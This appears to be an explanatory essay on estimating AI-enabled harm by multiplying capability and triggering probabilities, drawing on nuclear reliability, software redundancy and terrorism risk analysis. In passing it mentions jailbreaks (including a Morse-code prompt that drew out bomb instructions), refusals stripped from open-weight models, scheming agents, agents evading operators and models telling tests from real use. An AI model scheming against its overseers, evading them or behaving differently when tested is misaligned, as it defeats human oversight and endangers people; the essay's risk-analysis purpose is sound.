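# Estimating the Probability of AI-Enabled Harm from Capability and Triggering

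## What it means to multiply capability by triggering

A dangerous capability in an AI system does harm only if something triggers it. A language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) might be able to guide a beginner into a hospital's network and still do no damage, because nobody asks it to or because it refuses everyone who does. People who estimate the risk therefore consider separately whether a system has a dangerous capability and whether someone or something triggers it. This separation applies to misuse, where a person intends the harm and an AI system helps. It also applies to loss of control, where an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop or correct it.

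### The formula

An estimate starts from a harmful event, H, with a definition tight enough for people to agree later on whether it happened. "An AI cyberattack" is too loose. "Within a year of this model's release, a person with no training in hacking uses it to shut down a hospital's network" will do. Two other events lead up to H. Capability existence, C, is the event that the AI system can produce the specified dangerous result under some realistic use. Triggering, T, is the event that a condition arises which brings out the capability if it is there: a user's attempt, a prompt, or an agent's own situation. The probability of H is then a product:

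**P(H) = P(C) × P(T | C) × P(harm | C, T)**

The upright bar means "given that", so P(T | C) is the probability of a trigger in a world where the capability exists.

Suppose a wood with a few holiday cabins at its edge is dry enough to burn on one summer weekend in five. On one dry weekend in ten, a visitor starts a fire by dropping a match or leaving a barbecue smouldering, and one in four of these fires reaches a cabin. The chance of losing a cabin on a given summer weekend is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

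The hospital case works the same way, here with invented numbers. Suppose assessors think there is a 0.3 probability that the model can guide a beginner through the attack. If it can, they think there is a 0.2 probability that some beginner tries the attack within the year and gets the model to cooperate. If that happens too, they think there is a 0.1 probability that the attack shuts down the network. The product is 0.006, or 6 in 1,000.

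The third factor is easy to forget. For example, a hospital may have good backups, or a laboratory supplier may screen its orders for dangerous DNA. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, treats dangerous capability as only a measure of potential harm, because actual harm also depends on the user's intent, where the model runs and any filter on its output.

The formula is exact if H counts only harm that comes about through both the capability and the trigger. This excludes harm from an attacker who would have shut down the hospital anyway with ordinary tools. The formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds even if C and T are related. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the phases of a cyberattack, whose probabilities multiply because each is conditional on the success of every earlier phase. It is therefore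 a mistake to use P(T), the overall probability of a trigger, in place of P(T | C).

### What "exists" means

The 0.2 for the dry wood is a frequency, because about one weekend in five is dry. The 0.3 for the model measures the assessors' ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) about whether a model that has already been trained can guide a beginner through the attack. The model either can or can't, so better tests should move the 0.3 towards 0 or 1.

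If a thousand attackers use the same model, the capability is there for all of them or for none. The 3-in-10 chance that it is there applies once to the whole group, so the uncertainty about C does not average out as the number of attempts grows.

For a model that nobody has trained yet, C is a chance event in a more ordinary sense. Its developers have yet to choose the data, scale and methods, and they cannot fully predict the results. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, observed that frontier models display new capabilities that their developers often did not foresee. A forecast of C for a future model therefore reflects both ignorance and some real chance (aleatory uncertainty).

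Estimators must also decide how much effort counts as "realistic use." *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as whatever a system can do under ideal conditions. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the answer depend on how the model is released. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, they would count every capability that a well-resourced actor could extract by further training. A model that stays on the provider's servers can be judged with its refusals and monitoring in place.

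Refusals can be counted in either C or T, but not in both. Here they are counted in T, so C covers what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, and the safeguards lower the probability that anyone does.

### Three kinds of trigger

A person may decide to attempt harm, a prompt may get past the model's refusal, or an agent may take a harmful action that nobody asked for.

Misuse of a hosted chatbot normally needs the first two together. The 0.2 in the hospital example could be the product of a 0.5 chance that a beginner tries within the year and a 0.4 chance that, given a try, some prompt works. These estimates need different evidence because the first is about people's intentions and the second is about software. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked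 in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. With an open-weight model, the second probability may be close to 1, because a user can download a copy from which somebody else has already removed the refusals. The chance of triggering then depends mostly on whether someone decides to attempt harm.

Loss of control depends mainly on the agent's propensity, meaning how often it takes an action it is able to take when nobody has asked for it. But people can also contribute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives two requirements for the scenarios that researchers commonly discuss. AI systems must have capabilities that would let them undermine human control, and some systems must then use those capabilities, either because someone designed them to or because technical faults produce unintended behaviour. Designing a system to do this is a human decision, even though the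 resulting harm is a loss of control.

To estimate the probability of harm, we multiply the probabilities of the steps along each route and add the results across separate routes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds two routes in a safety case for a company it calls RobotCorp, where the probability of harm without human malice must stay below 1 in 20,000. It allots half of that, 1 in 40,000, to mistakes and the other half to scheming, in which an agent covertly works against the people in charge of it. Their sum is a valid upper bound whether or not mistakes and scheming are related, because the probability that at least one of two events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Both 1 in 40,000 figures are limits that the safety case must still justify, not measurements.

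### Why the trigger depends on the capability

Two events are independent if learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the other. Sparks and dryness in the wood are not independent, because hot weather both dries the wood and brings people out with barbecues. Hot weather is a common cause, a single factor that changes the probability of several events. Here it produces positive dependence, which means each event is more likely when the other occurs. Over all summer weekends, dry or damp, visitors might start a fire on only 4 in 100. Using that overall figure in the product would give 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, when the true answer is 1 in 200.

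Now suppose that a warden closes the wood whenever it is dry, and that sparks on dry weekends fall to 1 in 100. The dependence has turned negative, and the chance of losing a cabin drops to 1 in 2,000. Nothing about the wood's ability to burn has changed. (The section on probability theory works out how much dependence can move the product in general.)

Four sources of dependence matter for AI.

First, many products share training because they run on a few base models, so an ability or a flaw in refusals found in one product will often appear in others built on the same model. Tse and colleagues expect such shared components to produce correlated and cascading failures. Treating ten products on one base model as ten separate chances of failure is therefore probably a mistake.

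Common prompts have a similar effect on the user's side. Tse and colleagues describe ordinary users as people who rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that defeat refusals) and other ready-made tools rather than modifying a model themselves. One skilled person's discovery can therefore let many others trigger a capability that they would have failed to trigger alone.

Attackers also choose where to direct their effort. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that malicious actors may invest heavily in drawing out a system's capabilities once it offers them something new or saves them enough money. This makes triggering more likely when capability is higher. Attackers rarely make serious attempts with a model that is useless for an attack, so a low rate of attempts with weak models is poor evidence of how often they would try with a strong one.

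Developers, by contrast, can lower P(T | C) by adding safeguards or slowing release, as the section on adversary models discusses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners examined GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in controlled settings before its developer published the full weights. This applies only to capabilities that the developer knows or suspects, though, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous ones could escape detection before deployment, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

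Attackers' choices and developers' responses push the dependence between capability and triggering in opposite directions, so its overall sign is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between models and kinds of harm.

### Why anyone wants the split

AI companies decide on safeguards mostly by measuring capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which are the capabilities at which a model needs extra safety measures, from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation in the United States uses a risk threshold. Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies seemed to Koessler and colleagues to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much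 less on how likely that was.

AI developers' policies in 2026 treat cyber risk differently. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" level without crossing Google DeepMind's line. A policy can also mention harm without explaining how to estimate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found minimal detail on how OpenAI determines the severity and probability in its risk models.

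Phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) shows that a large gain in capability can add little measured harm. Language models write fluent messages, and developers have reported that criminals use them for this. Yet *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared. That is weak evidence about later and stronger models, and reports miss many attacks. The complaint data also don't show which factor was small. Criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools, or phishing may already have been so cheap that the tools added little.

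Leaving triggering out of the estimate is defensible. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). In the formula, this sets P(T | C) to 1. The assessor then doesn't have to guess what unknown attackers plan to do, and the estimate errs on the side of caution. But Koessler and colleagues argue that this can make thresholds too restrictive when other things would have prevented the harm, such as attackers' lack of access or society's defences.

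A capability close to zero makes triggering irrelevant. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses tests to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary abilities. The argument is valid, but it needs tests that can show a capability is absent. According to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, tests at the time could not rule out a given harmful capability. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), high-confidence estimates of worst-case risk are still described as beyond established methods.

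So separating capability from triggering matters most in intermediate cases, where a capability is likely or proven and the decision depends on who will use it and with what result. Even there, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help set them. They regard such estimates, including the product of capability and triggering, as too unreliable to determine the decision.

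### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Josh Goldstein of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and Girish Sastry of OpenAI developed an early framework similar to this one. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of a system X and a malicious use Y into three stages. These stages correspond fairly well to the factors above, although the framework does not multiply probabilities and CSET leaves severity to other research in its summary.

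Plausibility is whether X can do Y at all, even once. Testers usually find out by red-teaming, which means playing the attacker. The result is evidence about C, but success is far more informative than failure, because a better prompt or an added tool might have worked where the testers failed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, and cite the finding that putting "Take a deep breath" before a request improved a model's performance. A failure is stronger evidence if the testers have trained the model specifically to do Y and it still cannot.

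Performance is how well X does Y, including how reliably and cheaply it does so and what advantage it has over other means. In one field experiment, researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators letters, some written by people and some by a language model, and the legislators answered the machine-written ones only a few percent less often. Assessing performance also requires a comparison with existing tools. Students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, with instructions, but the exercise did not test whether a search engine would have served them as well. Follow-up studies that measured uplift (the advantage due to AI) had less clear results.

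A tool's performance affects both factors. Better performance raises the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives attackers more reason to choose the tool. Goldstein and Sastry make this second link when they treat a tool's usefulness to a bad actor as a guide to its likely use, which amounts to estimating the probability of triggering given the capability.

Observed use is whether people do Y with X in practice, who they are and how often they do it. Companies' monitoring, investigations by journalists and researchers, and incident databases provide the most direct evidence on triggering. This evidence can correct bad guesses about intentions. In the 1980s, American officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. However, many misuses go undetected, and the detected ones may be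 unlike the rest. People may also use a more capable successor to a system differently.

Goldstein and Sastry wrote mainly about people using AI systems, not about agents acting by themselves. The first two stages also apply fairly easily to agents, since testers can still find out whether an agent could evade its operators and how reliably. The third stage needs rethinking because there may be no malicious user to look for. Investigators have to examine what agents did when nobody had asked for harm and how many chances they had to do it.

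## Probability theory: how dependence changes the product

In the wood with the holiday cabins, using the overall rate of fires instead of the rate on dry weekends understated the risk by a factor of two and a half. The error can be far larger. Its size depends on how closely capability and triggering are related and how small their probabilities are. It also depends on whether the estimator wants the chance of a single event, the chance of at least one event in many attempts, or the expected number of events. Much of the relevant theory comes from people who assess nuclear plants and aircraft, where safety often depends on two protections being unlikely to fail together.

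### Covariance and bounds

Give C an indicator, a number that equals 1 if the capability exists and 0 if it does not, and give T one in the same way. The average value of an indicator is the probability of its event. The product of the two indicators equals 1 only if both events occur, so its average is P(C and T). Covariance is by definition the average of the product minus the product of the averages, and rearranging that definition gives:

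**P(C and T) = P(C) × P(T) + Cov(C, T)**

The covariance is zero under independence and otherwise has the same sign as the dependence. It equals P(C) × [P(T | C) − P(T)], which is the error in the product from using P(T) instead of P(T | C).

In the hospital example, 0.2 was the probability of a trigger given the capability. Suppose instead that the assessors have only the overall probabilities, P(C) = 0.3 and P(T) = 0.2. If C and T are independent, their joint probability is 0.06. If the assessors don't know how C and T depend on each other, the joint probability could be anything from 0 to 0.2.

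The upper limit holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit follows from the probability that at least one of the events happens, which is P(C) + P(T) − P(C and T). This cannot exceed 1, so P(C and T) must be at least P(C) + P(T) − 1. Here that is −0.5, but a probability can't be negative, so the lower limit is 0. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) credits the mathematician Maurice Fréchet with proving that no tighter limits are possible without information about the dependence.

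The joint probability could plausibly reach either extreme. It is 0.2 if attackers try to misuse only models that have the capability, in which case P(T | C) is two-thirds. It is 0 if the developer finds and withdraws every capable model before anyone can misuse it. A more moderate case is P(T | C) = 0.4, twice the overall rate of triggering, which gives a joint probability of 0.12.

Knowing only the sign of the dependence narrows the range. With the figures above, the joint probability lies between 0.06 and 0.2 if the dependence is non-negative, and between 0 and 0.06 if it is non-positive. Ferson and colleagues point out that an analyst might be confident, for example, that components with the same manufacturing and repair history are not negatively dependent, but for AI misuse even the sign can be uncertain.

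Uncertain inputs widen the range again. If P(C) could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 and P(T) anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the joint probability lies between 0.02 and 0.12 if C and T are independent, and between 0 and 0.3 if we assume nothing about their dependence.

Analysts sometimes express dependence as a correlation between −1 and 1, which is the covariance rescaled. For two events, however, the probabilities themselves restrict which correlations are possible. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the correlation can only lie between about −0.33 and 0.76. Someone who enters −1 to represent "as opposed as possible" gets an impossible joint probability of −0.12. Stating P(T | C) directly avoids this problem and is easier to argue about.

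Dependence can raise the joint probability by a larger factor when the events are rarer. The upper limit equals the independent product divided by the larger of the two probabilities. For probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the limit is only about 3 times the product. For probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, independence gives 2 in a million, while the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, or 500 times as much. An estimate that reaches a tiny number by multiplying small ones is therefore very sensitive to its assumption about dependence.

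Adding probabilities, as the RobotCorp safety case does, is much safer, because the chance that at least one of those two rare events happens must be between 0.002 and 0.003, however the events depend on each other.

### A safety system with two channels

In the early 1990s, assessors had to judge the reliability of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. It had a primary and a secondary system, either of which could shut the reactor down by itself. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary system was hard-wired and far simpler, and someone might reasonably claim that its design had no faults.

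If two complex software systems each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, it is wrong to multiply the rates and claim that both fail together on 1 demand in a million, because both might fail on the same difficult demands. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) justifies a different product for a system with a complex channel, A, and a simple channel, B. It multiplies the probability that A fails on a demand, pA, by the probability that B is imperfect, pB. B is imperfect if it would fail on at least one demand.

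The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance of system failure is then no greater than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B has a fault does not depend on the demand, so B's imperfection gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand. The two events are therefore independent once the values of pA and pB are fixed (conditionally independent), and the chance of system failure is at most pA × pB.

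However, assessors don't know pA and pB, and the same evidence can change their beliefs about both. If A fails in testing, for example, they may doubt that the developers understood what the plant required, and that doubt also applies to B. When beliefs about pA and pB rise and fall together, the average of the product is greater than the product of the averages. The two failures can therefore be dependent given what the assessors know, even if they are independent given the true values of pA and pB.

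Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only good reason for such linked beliefs is the fear of a fault common to both channels. They therefore assign a probability, q, to such a fault and assume that the system is certain to fail if it exists. The bound becomes roughly q + (pA × pB), using assessors' average estimates in place of known values. In their example, q is 1 in 100,000, pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, so the total is about 1 in 50,000. Improving the channels soon stops helping because it doesn't reduce q. If pA and pB both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

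On an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005, a common fault disabled both the fuel pumping and the low-fuel warning. Two engines stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew landed in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the system relied on whichever it rated healthier, but that one could not send commands. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer did not act on its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Both failures happened because the designers had misjudged what counted as a healthy computer.

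Assessors can also combine the two estimates without modelling the dependence between their beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the method as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 1 in 100 million. The same rule works for P(C) and P(T | C), but the doubts build up quickly. Someone who is 80% sure of a limit on one and 70% sure of a limit on the other can be only 50% sure of the limit on the product.

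Littlewood and Rushby's treatment of needless shutdowns matches the case of a dangerous capability and its trigger more closely than the two-channel result, which concerns a failure in one system and a flaw in another. Channel B can cause a needless shutdown only if it has a fault, so they bound the rate by multiplying the probability that B is imperfect by the rate of needless shutdowns if it is. This has the form P(C) × P(T | C), with the trigger conditional on the flaw from the start. The absence of a capability corresponds to perfection, since no prompt can draw out an ability that a model doesn't have.

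With AI, there is often reason for an assessor's beliefs about P(C) and P(T | C) to be dependent too. A tester who gets past a model's refusals and finds expert hacking advice should raise their estimates of both. By contrast, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that assessors' beliefs about needless shutdowns may well be independent, since they see no reason for the failure rate of an imperfect channel to depend on the probability that the channel is imperfect.

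The assumption that demands arise regardless of the flaw does not carry over to AI misuse. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the conditional independence with two urns, one full of possible demands and the other full of programs that developers might have written. A draw from one urn has no effect on a draw from the other. That is reasonable for a reactor, because a fault in the backup doesn't cause the reactor to overheat. But attackers can find out what a model is able to do before they decide whether to use it, so the demand can depend on which program was drawn.

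Claims of perfection are also hard to justify for AI safeguards. Littlewood and Rushby expect the evidence for such claims to come from very simple designs, extensive analysis and, where possible, formal proof. A large language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests is not simple, and nobody has proved that it always refuses.

### When two estimates share the same ignorance

Nuclear engineers call the problem of linked beliefs "state-of-knowledge correlation." A plant may have dozens of similar pumps, and analysts usually estimate the failure rate of each from the same pooled records. If those records make pumps look more reliable than they are, the estimated failure rate is too low for every pump.

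Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, work through the effect for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. (A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment.) In their example two valves sit in parallel, and the system fails if neither opens. Both have the same unknown failure probability, X. Even if the valves fail independently once X is fixed, the chance that both fail is X², and an analyst who is unsure of X has to average X² over its possible values. By the definition of variance,

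**average of X² = (average of X)² + variance of X**

Multiplying the two average failure probabilities leaves out the variance. With the data that Drouin and colleagues use, the product is 2.3 in a million, but the correct answer is 6.0 in a million, about 2.7 times the product. Multiplying the averages also understates the variance of the system's failure probability about fiftyfold, which makes the result look much more certain than it is.

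The same thing can happen with two stages of an AI-assisted attack. Suppose both stages depend on the same skill of the model and so have the same probability of success. Assessors think this probability is either 0.001 or 0.1, with equal odds. The average for each stage is 0.0505, and multiplying the averages gives 0.0026. But the stages are either both hard for the model or both easy, so the true product is either 0.000001 or 0.01. Its average is 0.0050, nearly twice as high. With a third stage that depended on the same skill, the true average would be nearly four times the product of the separate averages.

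The simple product can also be too high when uncertainty about one stage is linked to uncertainty about the other. Suppose one stage is the model's skill and the other is the chance of getting past its safeguards, and the assessors expect the developer to guard a skilled model closely and a weak one loosely. If the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.001 for a skilled model, and 0.001 and 0.1 for a weak one, their product is 0.0001 in either case. If both cases are equally likely, each probability averages about 0.05, and multiplying the averages gives about 0.0025, which is roughly 25 times too high.

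State-of-knowledge correlation arises when analysts estimate the failure probabilities of several pumps from the same poor records. The estimates would be correlated even if the pumps never shared a cause of failure. In a common-cause failure, the pumps themselves are linked, as when a flood disables several of them together. Drouin and colleagues warn that modelling one of these effects does not account for the other.

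The usual remedy is simulation. On each run, the computer draws one failure rate from the range of plausible values and uses it for every component whose rate was estimated from the same data, instead of drawing a new rate for each. Models of AI-assisted attacks need the same care when several steps rest on one judgement about the AI model (see the section on cyberattack and safeguard models). Drouin and colleagues also caution against discarding unlikely combinations of failures too early. Nuclear analysts often drop any combination below a cut-off such as 1 in a billion per year, and if they ignore the correlation when calculating frequencies, they may drop a combination that is above the cut-off.

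In nuclear practice, the correlation often has a modest overall effect. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, found that it raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several sample plant models, but could be significant for particular accidents, such as two valves rupturing together. The effect also grows with the width of the uncertainty. For pairs of components whose failure rates are known to within a factor of about 3, the correlation changes the total by less than 10% as long as such pairs account for less than about 18% of the risk. With a factor of 10, that limit drops to about 2%.

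The two possible values in the example, 0.001 and 0.1, differ by a factor of 100, which is plausible for a capability that nobody has measured well. The reassurance that nuclear analysts can take from their models is therefore unlikely to extend to AI.

### Hard cases that defeat both safeguards

Better data can remove state-of-knowledge correlation. Failures can also be dependent because some inputs are harder to handle than others, and this dependence would remain even if every average failure rate were known exactly.

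Software engineers encountered dependent failures in N-version programming, an idea from 1978. Several teams write the same program separately from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. If the teams make different mistakes, two correct versions out of three will outvote a faulty one. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether the mistakes were independent, using 27 versions of one program. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each version went through a million tests. He quotes their conclusion that the data rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level. Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the particular problem in their experiment.

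Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later work has supported the main finding, and Zhao and colleagues treat it as well established that such independence can't be assumed in general. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions of a program again, now that language models have made each one cheap to produce.

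In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee model why programs written separately still fail together. Each input has a difficulty, which is the probability that a version picked at random from all possible versions would fail on it. For any one input, two versions fail independently, so the chance that both fail is the difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, that chance equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, so failures are independent overall only if every input is equally difficult. The formula is the same as for the valves, except that the variance here describes differences between inputs rather than the analysts' ignorance.

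Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions produced by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. The covariance between input difficulty under the two methods then replaces the variance. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

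Two safeguards on a language model can stand in for the two programs. Suppose each safeguard fails with probability 0.5 on a hard 1% of prompts and with probability 0.001 on the rest, and that the failures are independent within each group. Each safeguard then fails on about 0.6% of prompts overall. If their failures were also independent across all prompts, both would fail on about 1 prompt in 28,000. Instead, both fail on about 1 in 400, roughly 70 times as often, and nearly all of these joint failures occur on the hard prompts. When one safeguard fails, the prompt is probably a hard one, so the other safeguard has a 42% chance of failing too.

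Now suppose that the hard prompts for one safeguard are all easy for the other. Each still fails on 0.6% of prompts, but both fail on only about 1 prompt in 91,000, a third of the rate under independence. An evaluation that reported only each safeguard's overall failure rate would give the same results for this arrangement and the earlier one, even though the earlier one lets through more than 200 times as many harmful prompts.

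Even when both safeguards tend to fail on the same prompts, adding the second cuts failures from 0.6% of prompts to 0.25%. This is much less than the 167-fold reduction that independence would give. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini take a similar view of design diversity in software. They consider it clear that diversity brings some improvement, but they find no agreement on how much and say that the reliability of any particular system remains hard to evaluate.

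The variance is the crucial number, and it is awkward to measure. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the difficulty model as essentially conceptual for this reason. In the example with shared hard prompts, a tester who tried 100 prompts at random would have a 37% chance of meeting none of the hard ones. Those prompts would give no sign that the safeguards fail together on 1 prompt in 400, and at the failure rates for easy prompts the product would be 1 in a million. (The section on prompt sampling looks at how much prompts vary in practice.)

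Testing two safeguards together avoids the assumption that they fail independently, but it takes an enormous number of trials to show that joint failures are very rare. Showing with 95% confidence that both fail on fewer than 1 prompt in 100 million would take about 300 million random trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli described a similar problem for fault-tolerant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at very low failure rates, and they found the subjective arguments for it too weak to accept it as an axiom.

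### Many attempts at one capability

Positive dependence has made the joint event more likely in every case so far, but over many attempts it can, in one sense, make harm less likely, because all the attempts depend on the same capability.

Suppose the probability that the capability exists, P(C), is 0.1, and that if it exists, each attempt has a 1% chance of triggering harm. Averaged over both possibilities, each attempt has a 0.1% chance. If 1,000 attempts were independent, each with that 0.1% chance, the probability of at least one harmful event would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

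That is wrong, because there is a 90% chance that the capability does not exist, in which case no number of attempts will produce harm. If it does exist, 1,000 attempts make harm almost certain (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is more than 99.99%). The probability of harm is therefore 0.1 × 0.9999, or about 10%.

The two methods barely differ when attempts are few, which makes the mistake easy to miss in a small pilot study.

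| Attempts | Chance of at least one event, one shared capability | Same chance, attempts treated as independent | Expected events, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 6.3% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10% | more than 99.9% | 10 |

The chance of at least one event cannot exceed P(C), however long the model stays in use. Zhao and colleagues note the complementary bound in reliability engineering, that a program's probability of running without failure for any length of time is at least its probability of being perfect.

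With 1,000 attempts, the expected number of events is one under both methods, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not its parts are related. But if every attempt depends on the same capability, this average combines a 90% chance of no events with a 10% chance of about ten. The probability of five or more events is then 9.7%, against about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. A single event would also prove that the capability exists, which would raise the chance of harm from the next attempt from 0.1% to 1%.

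This calculation still assumes that attempts are independent once the capability exists. A shared jailbreak would violate that assumption. In the extreme case, all 1,000 users try the same prompt, which has a 1% chance of working for all of them and otherwise fails. The chance of any harm falls to 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, but the expected number of events is still one, because a success would produce 1,000 events. Real attempts probably fall between independence and complete dependence, since some attackers copy a published prompt and others write their own.

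Dependence can raise or lower an estimate, depending on the quantity being estimated. If harm requires two safeguards to fail on the same prompt, positive dependence between the failures makes harm more likely. If one success in many attempts is enough to cause harm, positive dependence between the attempts lowers the chance of at least one harmful event but makes a cluster of them more likely. The expected number of events stays the same as long as the chance per attempt does.

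Which number to use depends on the decision. A developer that wants to keep the probability of even one attack below some limit needs the 10%. A hospital network working out how many attacks it might have to handle in the same year should plan for the case where the capability exists and the expected number of attacks is ten.

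## Adversary models: attackers and developers who respond to capability

Attackers and developers both respond to what an AI model can do, unlike the random demands on a reactor's safety system. Terrorism analysts argued about how to model such responses long before AI developers had to, and most of their arguments also apply to AI.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

In the 2004 fiscal year, the US Department of Homeland Security gave $675 million to the 50 urban areas it considered most at risk of terrorist attack. Critics complained that it had calculated the risks badly. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a definition:

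**Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence**

Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way within a specific period, such as the annual probability of a radiological attack on a city's football stadium. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage if it happens. Consequence is the average amount of damage if the attack does any. Multiplying the three gives the expected damage over the period.

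Threat corresponds to whether anyone makes an attempt, which is the part of triggering that depends on people's decisions. Vulnerability covers everything that determines whether an attempt succeeds: whether the AI system has the capability, whether a prompt gets past its refusals and whether the target's defences stop it. Consequence has no counterpart in P(C) × P(T | C) × P(harm | C, T), because that product gives the probability of a defined harm, not its size.

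The match is imperfect because RAND counts people as a threat only if they have both the intent and the capability to do damage. A model that helps a would-be attacker learn how to attack therefore raises threat. If it also makes the attack more likely to succeed, it raises vulnerability too, so the model's capability is a common cause of both factors.

### How the product can rank the wrong risk first

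Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its factors. Brown and Cox (2011) added in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that these correlations can reverse the order in which the formula ranks risks.

Suppose a safety team has time to work on only one of two AI models, and a successful attack would do the same damage with either. For model A, there is a 50% chance that a working attack method is circulating. If one is, someone will certainly attack and succeed, so threat and vulnerability are both 1; otherwise, both are 0. For model B, threat and vulnerability are both fixed at 0.6.

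| | Average threat | Average vulnerability | Product of averages | True chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A team using the formula would prioritize model B, although a successful attack is more likely with model A. The formula leaves out the covariance between threat and vulnerability, which makes A's score 0.25 too low.

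RAND's own definition would have avoided the mistake because it makes vulnerability conditional on an attack. Every attack using model A succeeds, so the product is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The error occurs when one person scores threat, another scores vulnerability, and neither asks whether attacks tend to happen when they are most likely to work.

### Attackers who do their own research

Even a correctly conditional estimate can fail if attackers know something the estimator doesn't, or if they read the estimate. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the list avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. He picks the third, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely have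 no chance of happening.

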